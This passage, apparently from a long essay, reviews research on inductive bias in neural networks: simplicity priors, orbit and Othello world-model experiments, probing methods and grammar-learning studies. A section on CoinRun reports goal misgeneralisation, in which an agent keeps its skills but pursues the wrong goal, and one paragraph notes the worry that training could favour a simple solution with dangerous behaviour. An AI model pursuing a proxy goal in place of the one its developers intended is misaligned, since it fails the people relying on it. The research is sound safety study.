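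The preference also leads networks to rely on shortcuts, which are simple features that predict the labels in training but not elsewhere. Teney and colleagues trained a network on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, either of which was enough to determine the label. With ReLU activations, the network relied entirely on the digit and did no better than chance when only the photograph determined the label. With a different activation function, it relied more on the photograph, though with enough training it came to rely mainly on the digit again. Because of such shortcuts, *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to hard problems. If engineers have struggled with a problem for decades, a very simple solution that passes the usual tests is likely to depend on an accidental pattern in the data.

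Only some of this evidence counts against preferring short descriptions. Teney and colleagues measured complexity by how much a network's output rises and falls along a straight line between two training examples, which is closer to roughness than to description length. One of their tasks was to add two numbers and subtract 27 if the total reached 27. The rule is short, but its answer drops abruptly from 26 to 0. The network learned it about ten times as fast with a suitable activation function as with ReLU. Maxwell's distinction applies here, because a bias towards smooth functions can prevent a network from finding a rule with a very short description. The researchers also chose most of their tasks because they expected ReLU to do badly on them, so the results show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

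A mathematical result shows how a preference for simplicity can outweigh accuracy even when the better solution is available. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can give the same function. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain it by comparing two regions of a network's parameter space. After n training examples, a Bayesian learner favours the region with the lower value of

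n × ℓ + λ × log n

leaving out smaller terms. Here ℓ is the average training loss of the best solution in the region. The other quantity, λ, measures that solution's complexity, and is low if many nearby parameter settings do almost equally well.

Suppose that an accurate solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but that its λ is higher by 10. After 1,000 examples, its accuracy adds 10 points to its score and its complexity subtracts about 69, so the learner favours the simple solution. After 10,000 examples, accuracy adds 100 points and complexity subtracts about 92, so the learner favours the accurate one. The preference reverses at roughly 9,100 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a learner could similarly favour a simple solution with dangerous behaviour over a more complicated one that does what people intended.

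If two solutions fit the training data equally well, they differ only in the complexity term, and the preference for the simpler one grows without limit as data accumulate. Solomonoff's predictor keeps the odds between two programs fixed if they fit equally well. On this analysis, more data of the same kind would make a network more confident in a false theory that is simpler than the true one and fits equally well. But the result applies to Bayesian learners, and gradient descent may not find the solutions they favour. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treat the link between this result and ordinary training as a hypothesis with some experimental support.

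### What scale adds

A larger network may benefit mainly from having more solutions available. Near the interpolation threshold, few parameter settings fit all the data, so the network must use one of them even if the resulting function is contrived. Far beyond the threshold, many settings fit, and the same bias toward simplicity can select a simpler function. This would explain double descent without assuming that larger networks have a stronger bias. It would also mean that scale improves the search for a solution, and that the benefit depends on whether the bias guiding the search suits the problem.

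There is less evidence that size strengthens the built-in preference. Mingard and colleagues found that their small network behaved much like the mathematical limit of an infinitely wide one, and concluded that size is not an important factor in why networks generalise at all. Teney and colleagues likewise report that a network's width affects its capacity but not its inductive biases. Both studies concern fairly basic networks. Mingard and colleagues think much of recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from further biases that arise during training.

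Scale also brings more varied data, from which a model can learn a bias it did not start with. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011) presents a theory of this, developed long before modern language models. It considers a learner that faces many related tasks from one environment, such as recognising different handwritten characters, and looks for a set of hypotheses that contains good solutions to many of them. Baxter proves that, under certain restrictions, a set that works well on enough training tasks will also work well on new tasks from the same environment.

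An earlier paper of his, *Learning Model Bias*, shows how sharing a bias can reduce the data each task needs. For suitable environments, the number of examples per task is at most proportional to a + b/n, where n is the number of tasks. If a is 10 and b is 1,000, a single task needs about 1,010 examples, while 100 tasks need about 20 each. The number falls because examples from every task help the learner find what the tasks have in common. A learner trained on many such tasks would look more intelligent on the next one than a learner that started from nothing, even if both searched equally well.

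Teney's experiments contain a small example of learned bias. They scored networks on 22 arithmetical and algebraic tasks by comparing each network's accuracy or speed of learning with the best result on that task. ReLU networks averaged 19.9%. Networks with an activation function that the program had designed for just one of the tasks averaged 54.0% across all 22, and networks with one designed for all the tasks together averaged 61.5%. The bias that suited one task often suited the others too. The stronger preference for simple strings in trained GPT-2 models may also be learned, since those models were trained on a great deal of structured text.

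A learner that learns its bias still depends on assumptions. In Baxter's model, someone must supply the range of hypothesis sets to search, and the guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment as the old ones. Practice on many alphabets gives good reason to expect a learner to succeed with another alphabet, but not with musical notation. If a language model learns its bias from human writing, that bias is most likely to suit problems that resemble those people write about. It may also suit problems with an unfamiliar hidden cause, but the model's success on text would not guarantee that.

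## Experiments in which the true law is known

It is hard to check whether a language model's latent theory is true, because nobody can list all the causes behind the text it was trained on. Researchers therefore simulate a world whose rules they know, train a network on records from the simulation, and look in the network for a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules that generate the data.

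### From Kepler to Newton

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler showed that planets move along ellipses with the sun at one focus. This let astronomers predict where a planet would be, but it did not explain the ellipses or help with other problems. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to an apple falling from a tree. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns Newton's law.

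The researchers used Newton's laws to simulate stars with up to ten planets each, leaving out the planets' slight pull on one another. Each sequence recorded the positions of the star and its planets at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as tokens, so the network predicted positions the way a language model predicts words. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million of these sequences, or 20 billion tokens.

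The network generalised correctly to new solar systems similar to those in its training data, predicting their orbits with an R² above 0.9999. When it forecast 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

### The inductive bias probe

To find out what produced these forecasts, Vafa and colleagues studied how the network generalises from a small amount of new data. They started from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learner favours some functions over others. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of the bodies (their masses, relative positions and relative velocities) determines how they move next. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should therefore favour functions of this state.

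The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe. They invent a small data set in which the answers depend only on the state, fine-tune the network on it (that is, continue training from the existing parameters), and record its predictions for other orbits. They then start again with a different data set. If the network extrapolates from the state, it should give nearly the same prediction for two orbits in nearly the same state each time, whatever the invented answers were.

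Vafa and colleagues used 100 data sets of 100 examples each to compare the network with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

They also fine-tuned the network to predict force. Given the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. To summarise its predictions for other systems, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They drew five samples of predictions and obtained five formulas, in which m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ is the star's.

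| Sample | Formula recovered for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these laws resembles Newton's, and three of them leave out distance. The search method works, since it found the correct law in all five samples when the researchers applied it to an oracle that averages the forces in the two most similar known states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

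The formulas should not be taken as descriptions of what the network computes. The program that produced them returns a formula for any numbers it receives, and it could use only a few operations, including sines and cosines. A cosine of a cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, so the formulas for samples 2 and 5 describe a force that hardly varies. The nested cosines suggest that the network's predictions followed no simple law, rather than that the network had learned a strange one.

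The researchers also tried an easier version, with only two bodies of similar mass in each system. They trained a new network on 10 million such systems and let it see two answers from each orbit before it predicted the others. It still did poorly, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to m₁/e^r.

### Board positions in Othello

Earlier experiments with the board game Othello had suggested that networks do learn world models. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a move flips any opposing discs it traps in a line. Someone with only a list of moves must work out the flips to know what the board looks like.

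In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from such lists, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then used probes, small models trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal numbers, to look for the colour of any disc on each square. Their nonlinear probes were between 88% and 98% accurate. A linear probe, which can only add up the internal numbers with fixed weights, reached at most 79%. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes do much better if they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

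A high score could come partly from squares that are predictable without computing any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing the network's board with the one that would result if no disc ever changed colour. In the player-relative coding, a linear probe was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the network must track most of the flips.

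The network also uses its representation of the board to predict moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Li and colleagues changed the network's internal numbers to represent a different board, after which it predicted moves that were legal on that board. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network also predicted legal moves in branches of the game it had not seen in training, so it had not simply memorised games.

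Vafa and colleagues applied their own probe to Othello and reached a less favourable conclusion. For worlds with a finite number of states, they assign each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled examples. One score measures how consistently the network gives the same answer to sequences that lead to the same state, and a second measures how well it separates sequences that lead to different states. Both scores are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one.

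The first test used a much simpler world, in which an agent moves left, moves right or stays still on a line of up to five positions. Starting from the left end, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both lead to position two, so a network that tracks position should treat them alike. All the networks always predicted legal moves on a line of five positions, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for treating sequences that lead to the same position alike and 0.68 for separating those that lead to different positions. An LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running summary after each token, scored 0.78 and 0.92. All the networks did worse as the line got longer.

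In Othello, the transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. After learning random labels, it scored 0.70 and 0.62, while a network with the same architecture but no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same labels. By this measure, training on 20 million games did not make the network any more likely to generalise from the board.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks generalise from the set of legal next moves. The fine-tuned networks were worse at telling two different boards apart when both allowed the same legal moves. Networks fine-tuned to output the whole board often produced one that contained errors but still allowed the correct moves. The set of legal next moves is coarser than the causal states a perfect forecaster must track, since two boards with the same legal moves now can allow different ones later.

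But another of their tests suggests that the network had learned something general about the board from the games. They trained networks to predict which colour has more discs, which the list of moves doesn't reveal directly. The transformer trained on games was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random parameters. Predicting random labels is an unusual task, because knowing one board's label doesn't help predict another's. A network may have a useful representation of the board and still fail to generalise from it when the labels are random.

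### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

The inductive bias probe changes the network it measures. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that this change led Vafa and colleagues to underestimate what the orbit network had learned. Internò and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network of the same size, but left its parameters unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its internal numbers.

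On 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, while the fully fine-tuned network's predictions correlated at only 0.05. A linear probe applied directly to the input positions reached 0.45, so much of the force computation happened in the network rather than in the probe. Symbolic regression on the probe's readings gave a formula containing 1/r² and a leftover term.

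Internò and colleagues then found that fine-tuning had caused the network's deeper layers to lose information about speed and distance but keep information about mass. They attribute the loss to the narrow range of the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass as the sun.

This explains the poor result on our own solar system better than it explains the five strange formulas, which Vafa and colleagues obtained after fine-tuning on thousands of systems. They say they sampled stars with between half and five times the sun's mass for those systems. The linear probe's readings were also off by about 25% on average, so the network represented force only roughly.

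Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues studied networks that had failed to predict a simulated supernova. Linear probes found almost no trace of the explosion's internal energy in these networks. A fully fine-tuned network predicted that energy with a correlation of 0.71, but only because it had learned to do so during fine-tuning.

The two groups measured different things. A linear probe on a frozen network shows what information is present, while the inductive bias probe shows what the network relies on when it learns something new. Sutskever's claim that good prediction requires understanding arguably needs both, since we would not usually say someone understands gravity if they cannot apply it to a new problem. The orbit network had a rough representation of force that didn't guide how it generalised from new data.

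### What it took to obtain a representation of force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had not learned Newton's law more precisely. They identified three missing inductive biases and added them one at a time.

Their first addition was spatial smoothness. When training begins, a transformer has no information about which bins are neighbours, so it represents bin 3,500 as no closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. In Vafa and colleagues' network, a linear probe could recover a bin's location with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. Because gravity depends on distance, the network needed accurate positions to compute it correctly.

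More data improved this internal map, but more bins made it worse. Liu and colleagues fitted a formula to experiments on a simple wave, and it implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Using more than about eight numbers to represent each bin didn't help, so a larger network was little use. They solved the problem by giving the network the coordinates directly instead of bins.

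This made the forecasts unstable. Each forecast becomes an input to the next, so small errors built up, and the predicted planet often fell into the star or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to make good forecasts from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, direct coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every data set size they tried.

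Even then, the network didn't represent force precisely. The remaining bias was temporal locality, which means predicting from the immediate past. Under Newton's laws, a planet's position and velocity determine where it goes next, and two successive positions are enough to estimate both. Liu and colleagues therefore varied how many past positions the network could see. They used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of an ellipse, such as its orientation and the lengths of its axes. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probes.

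| Positions the network can see | Force | Ellipse parameters | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 | Higher |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 | Lower |

When the network received two positions, the probe left about 0.1% of the variation in force unexplained, compared with about 10% when it received 100. The probe for the ellipse did better on the network that received 100. Liu and colleagues call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian.

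They describe their three biases as minimal because none of them refers to gravity. But they chose a limit of two positions because they knew that Newton's laws require exactly two. A researcher studying an unknown law would not know where to set this limit, and could not use the network's forecasts to find it, because the forecasts improved as the limit was relaxed.

Other researchers have also had to build suitable structure into their models. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts the orbit transformer with a network that represents bodies and the forces between each pair. The law of gravity can be recovered from that network, but Vafa and colleagues note that its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

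*Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026) reports a similar need in a different world, a grid of cells that all change according to one local rule. A standard image-processing network was given the whole grid for eight steps. Such networks can represent these rules exactly, but this one completed only 18.9% of new sequences correctly, and five times as much training made no difference. The paper's remedy is to store each observed situation together with what followed it.

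### Why the better forecaster represented the ellipse

The network that could see 100 positions forecast better than the one with less information, but it represented force less well. This result bears most directly on the claim about intelligence, because if accurate prediction led a learner towards the true cause, the better forecaster should also have represented force better.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of fitting an ellipse to its robustness against noise. Suppose each recorded coordinate is off by about 0.01 and the records are 0.2 time units apart, as theirs were. A velocity estimated from two positions is then off by about 0.07. In their units, a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 moves at a speed of 1, so the error is about 7%, and it affects every later forecast. An ellipse fitted to 100 positions averages out most of the errors. It is therefore better for forecasting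 an undisturbed orbit from imperfect data, even though the force produces the orbit.

Newton's law implies that a single planet orbiting a star follows an ellipse, so the Keplerian description is true of every orbit in the training data. If the positions are exact, the two accounts also predict the same positions at every later time.

Their predictions differ when something disturbs the planet. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 receives a push that raises its speed by 10%. It will swing out to a distance of about 1.53 before returning, while a learner that continues the old circle will keep predicting a distance of 1. A learner that computes the force from the latest two positions will be right again as soon as both positions come from after the push. The Keplerian network uses up to 100 positions, which cover 20 time units, so its input would include positions from the old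 orbit until the planet had gone around the new orbit more than twice. The network might discount the old positions, but nothing in its training data would have taught it to. Liu and colleagues expect the Newtonian network to handle unfamiliar situations better, although they call this speculation.

The Newtonian network also has a limitation. Every star in its training data had the same mass, so it never had to infer how strongly a star pulls. Around a heavier star, two positions would not be enough to detect the difference, because it takes a third to show how sharply the path bends. The network therefore represents the force around a star of one particular mass rather than the general law of gravitation.

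The ellipse is thus a true description of the training orbits, but it would fail under some changed conditions and does not describe what causes the motion. The network that used it met the weakest reading of the claim but not the strongest. Because the training data contained only undisturbed orbits, the force had no predictive advantage to offset its sensitivity to noise.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, a later study of orbits, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to output a planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, as well as its next position. This improved its forecasts of the orbit, but they warn that a network that outputs physical quantities more accurately does not necessarily make more reliable long-range forecasts.

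### More varied tasks

A learner that also had to predict cannonballs, comets and colliding stars might have more use for the force, since ellipses would not cover all these cases. An experiment with a simpler hidden cause, the map of the world, gives this idea some support. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, assigned code numbers to 5,075 real cities and trained transformers to answer geometrical questions about them, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data included the code numbers and the answers, but not the coordinates.

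Networks trained on a single kind of question mostly reached high accuracy, and linear probes could recover the cities' coordinates from most of them. But the networks' internal arrangements of the cities differed greatly depending on the kind of question. One trained on distances produced thread-like shapes, while one trained on angles produced something closer to a map. When Park trained networks on two or three kinds of question, their arrangements were much more alike, even when the networks had no kind of question in common. A network trained on all seven kinds arranged the cities in a recognisable world map.

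This is good evidence that varied training data can lead networks to a shared representation, which in this case was close to the truth. The networks trained on one task also predicted well, so accuracy alone did not produce the convergence.

Park then tested whether the seven-task network could use its map to learn about new places. He invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them. Training on angles enabled it to answer many other kinds of questions about the new cities, but training on their distances from other cities enabled it to answer only questions about distance. Distances to a few known cities are enough to locate a new one, yet after the distance training the network did not place the new cities on its map. As with the orbit network, having a good representation did not guarantee that the network would use it when learning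 something new.

One proposed remedy is to train a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, argue that next-token prediction alone does not inherently push a transformer to compress the past into a compact state with consistent rules. They report that adding the second objective led to more compact representations and better planning.

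### What a probe can establish

Most of this evidence depends on probes, and a probe can find only a quantity that the researchers already have in mind. Liu and colleagues looked for forces and ellipses because Newton and Kepler had described them. If their networks had used some third description, the probes could have missed it. The method used by Vafa and colleagues has the same limitation, since it compares a network with a world model that the researcher supplies. When a network fails the comparison, the method alone does not show what the network learned instead.

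A probe also learns from the researchers' labels, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from the network. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, measured how much comes from the network. They used a transformer with 350 million parameters, trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each example showed the program and the grid before and after it ran, but not the grid's intermediate states.

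A single example fits even strange interpretations of those steps. For instance, the final grid would be the same if "put down a marker" meant "jump to a random square" and the next command, "turn right", meant "go back, put down a marker and turn right".

Jin and Rinard trained one probe to read the true hidden steps, including the robot's position and direction, from the network's internal numbers. They trained another to read the steps that would have occurred if the commands had different meanings, such as "turn right" meaning "turn left". If the probes computed the steps entirely by themselves, they should be equally accurate, so any advantage on the true steps must come from what the network learned.

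For programs of lengths that had appeared in training, the most powerful probe was about 51% accurate and had an advantage of about 15 percentage points. For steps that produced grids the network had never seen, accuracy rose to about 58%, but the advantage was only about 7 points. The network had learned something about the hidden steps in both cases, but most of the probe's accuracy came from elsewhere, and the network contributed less where accuracy was higher. Studies that report only a probe's accuracy may therefore exaggerate what a network has learned.

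### Language models and scattered evidence

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and each learned about a single artificial world. A failure to find Newton's law from orbits alone may be weak evidence about systems that have read physics textbooks. Vafa and colleagues made a first attempt to test such systems, using three commercial language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

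In one experiment, researchers gave each language model 450 positions of a planet around a star, along with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the planet's orbit but called the forces only "outcomes". Along any one orbit, the force multiplied by the squared distance is constant, so a solver who thought of gravity could calculate every missing value from a single known one. Most of the predictions were poor, and symbolic regression on them did not recover Newton's law.

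Newton's law was certainly in these language models' training text, so their difficulty was in recognising that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better. But *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a more recent test of whether language models can discover laws, reports a case in which GPT-5.5 fitted the data better than a reference formula while recovering only part of the hidden law.

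Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues (2024) reported a more encouraging result in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned language models on documents that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. No single document identified the city, but a fine-tuned model could say that it was Paris and use this to answer other questions about it. The model had inferred a hidden cause from scattered evidence and could put it into words, so researchers didn't need a probe to find it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure was complicated.

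Park's network received the same kind of information about its Atlantic cities but could use it only to answer questions about distance. The comparison is loose, because the systems differed greatly in size and training. One difference is that the language model had already been trained on a lot of text about Paris. It had to identify which known place fitted the distances, whereas Park's network had to add a new place to its map. Newton's law was similarly absent from the orbit networks' training data, so they would have had to construct it from positions alone.

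## Experiments in which two rules fit the training data

The orbit networks could have predicted their training data from ellipses or from forces, and researchers needed probes to find out which the networks had learned. In a simpler method, the researcher chooses two rules in advance, trains a learner only on examples where both give the same answer, and then tests it on cases where they disagree. The learner's answers show which rule it follows. Because both rules fit the training data equally well, only inductive bias can explain why it follows one and not the other.

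In many of these experiments, both rules fit because the researcher left out every example on which the rules disagree. Calling one rule correct then means only that the researcher intended it. Similarly, a model trained on people's answers could learn either to report the truth or to predict what people would say.

### Grammar against surface patterns

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether pretraining a language model on more text changes which rule it learns. In one task, the model sorts sentences into two groups. In every training sentence from the first group, the main verb ends in "-ing" and "the" comes before "a". In the second group, neither is true. The model could therefore sort by the form of the main verb or by the order of "the" and "a". Each test sentence has only one of the two features, so the way the model sorts it shows which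 rule the model is using.

The researchers made 20 such tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length or capital letters. They fine-tuned 13 versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They had trained 12 of these themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. The thirteenth was the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion words.

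The researchers first tested whether the models could learn each feature alone, because a preference between two features means little if the model can detect only one of them. Most of the models could learn most of the features, but those trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the grammatical features.

When both rules fit, the models trained on up to a billion words mostly used the surface rule. Only the 30-billion-word model favoured grammar overall, and it still used the surface rule much of the time. The choice also depended on the features. For example, most models ignored sentence length but strongly preferred capital letters to grammar.

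The researchers then replaced a few training examples with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The models trained on a billion words switched to that rule when such examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data. The models trained on 10 million and 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those trained on a million words never fully switched. Inductive bias therefore affects how much evidence a learner needs, as well as which rule it chooses when the evidence fits both.

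The models learned to detect grammatical features long before they tended to rely on them, much as the orbit network represented force without using it to generalise. Training on more text seems to have given them a more useful bias, though the largest model was also trained on news and web pages, which the others were not. Both rules described these labels equally accurately, and the grammatical rule was better only because grammar matters in most other uses of language.

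### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the design to agents that learn from rewards. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the rules "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

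When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skill under changed conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

In this case the reward does have a true cause, because the game's program gives it for touching the coin. But the agent could hardly have learned this from its experience. The coin lay beside the end wall and touching it ended the level, so the agent had little chance to learn what happens at the end of a level without a coin. A more skilled agent would have reached the coin more reliably, but that would not have shown it why it was rewarded.

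The agent might also have learned to seek the wall. To test this, the researchers let it pass through the wall, and in all 114 cases where it got that far, it kept going right. The system also had a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the training of the component that acts. The coin made no detectable difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest just before the wall, so the two components had learned different wrong rules from the same levels.

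An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, which makes its score hard to interpret. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that ignored the coin collected it 55.5% of the time, and the standard agent collected it only 3.63 percentage points more often.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough to make the agent pursue them anywhere. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that pursued the coin after further learning, without reward, on the new levels. Those levels could show that the coin is not always at the end of the level, but not which of the two earned the reward, so the preference for the coin must have come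 from the learning method.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training showed that colour mattered more than shape. In another maze, the agent had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A bias towards one rule can therefore persist even when some of the data contradict that rule.

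### Questions formed by word order or sentence structure

Linguists have long studied a similar ambiguity in how children learn to ask questions. Two rules could each explain how "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" A word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while a structural rule moves the main verb's auxiliary. The rules produce different questions from "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The word-order rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", and the structural rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?"

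Children follow the structural rule from an early age. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that they are unlikely to hear enough examples to rule out the word-order rule, so they must be born knowing that sentences are organized into phrases. A network that learned the structural rule from ambiguous examples, without that knowledge built in, would weaken this argument.

Early experiments with networks gave it some support. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers strongly preferred rules based on word order, and concluded that language models' command of grammar comes from huge training sets rather than from their architecture. But in 2023, Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers learn the structural rule if training continues long after they have mastered the training examples. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024), by Ahuja, Balachandran and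 colleagues, attributed the conflicting results to a difference in what the networks had to predict.

Ahuja and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on 100,000 examples. In half, the network had to turn a statement into a question, and in the other half it had to copy the statement. Some of the statements to copy were like the one about the walrus who doesn't sing, so the training data included such sentences but never the questions formed from them.

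The researchers compared five training objectives. Almost all the networks scored close to 100% on sentences similar to the training examples. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, only language modelling, which requires the network to predict every word of the statement as well as the question, did well on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions, compared with 60% for the best alternative. Some of these runs scored 100% and others much less, although they differed only in their random seed.

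This supports part of Sutskever's argument. Sentence structure seems to be useful to a network that has to predict all the text, but not to one that predicts only the question. But the variation between seeds shows that a network could predict accurately without learning the structural rule.

Networks could also contain both rules at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a partly trained network that formed 30% of the disputed questions correctly and switched off some of its attention heads, the components that pass information between words. With one set of heads left on, the network always followed the structural rule, and with another it always followed word order. The researchers could find both sets through most of the remaining training. After they added 10,000 examples that only the structural rule explains, they could no longer find a set that made the network follow word order.

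Networks with a single head in each layer were an exception. They answered about 70% of the disputed questions correctly, but neither selection existed in them. Still, the result complicates any claim that a network has learned a single theory, since its behaviour may depend on the balance between two.

### Trading a grammar's length against its fit

Ahuja and colleagues argue that simplicity should be compared for whole grammars rather than for single rules, because a network that has to predict every word needs a grammar for whole sentences. The shortest such grammar may be structural, even though moving the first auxiliary looks like the simpler rule.

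They tested this idea on an easier task, choosing the verb that follows "my zebra by the yaks". The structural rule gives "swims", to agree with the zebra, and the word-order rule gives "swim", to agree with the nearest noun. The researchers wrote a grammar for each rule. The structural grammar builds sentences out of phrases, while the word-order grammar adds one word at a time. Following earlier work by Amy Perfors and colleagues, they scored each grammar by

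log posterior = log prior + log likelihood

The prior plays the same role as Solomonoff's weights and is lower for grammars that need more symbols and rules. The likelihood measures fit as the probability that the grammar gives to the training data. The researchers also scored two extreme grammars, one that lists every sentence pattern in the data and one that lets any kind of word follow any other.

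Both main grammars can produce every pattern in the training data. A pattern is a sequence such as "determiner, singular noun, verb". One data set had 120 patterns and the other had 12. The table shows each grammar's scores in natural logarithms, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Grammar | Prior (120 patterns) | Fit | Total | Prior (12 patterns) | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
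| Structural | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Word-order | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of patterns | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

The list fits the data best. With 12 patterns it gives each a probability of 1/12, so its fit is 12 × ln(1/12), or about −30. But the list grows with every new pattern, and with 120 patterns it is too long to be the best choice. The any-order grammar is very short, but it spreads its probability over so many meaningless sequences that it fits badly.

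With 120 patterns, the structural grammar has the best total. It fits slightly worse than the word-order grammar but needs only 38 rules instead of 63, because it can use one description of a noun phrase for both subjects and objects, whereas a word-by-word grammar has to repeat it. With 12 patterns, there is too little repetition to justify a detailed grammar, so the any-order grammar has the best total.

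The networks behaved similarly. After training on 50,000 sentences made from the 120 patterns, they chose the structurally correct verb almost every time. After training on the same number of sentences made from the 12 patterns, they chose it about half the time, so they favoured neither rule. Networks with two to twelve layers all failed to prefer the structural rule when trained on the 12 patterns. The preference for that rule therefore depended on the variety of the sentences, and extra layers could not make up for a lack of variety.

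A network could also have passed this test by making the verb agree with the first noun in the sentence. To check for this, the researchers scored every verb in each sentence. A network following the first-noun rule would get all the verbs right in only 33% of sentences, and the transformers did much better.

This account explains why the preference for structure appears only with varied data. The ranking of the grammars also stayed the same under 49 different settings of the prior. But the ideal learner agrees less closely with the networks for the 12 patterns. The structural grammar still beats the word-order grammar there by 17 points, so a learner choosing only between those two should have preferred structure. Ahuja and colleagues claim only that the ideal learner and the networks are correlated, not that the networks contain these grammars. Neither grammar is exactly the true source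 of the data, because each allows patterns that the researchers had left out.

### Old bird names

Large language models have many more possible explanations to draw on, because their training data covers almost every subject. In December 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning a language model to give birds outdated names. Afterwards, the model often behaved as if it were in the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

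The training data fit a narrow rule, "use old names for birds", and a broad one, "answer as someone in the nineteenth century would". An experimenter had deliberately selected the old names, but the model behaved as if the answers came from the nineteenth century.

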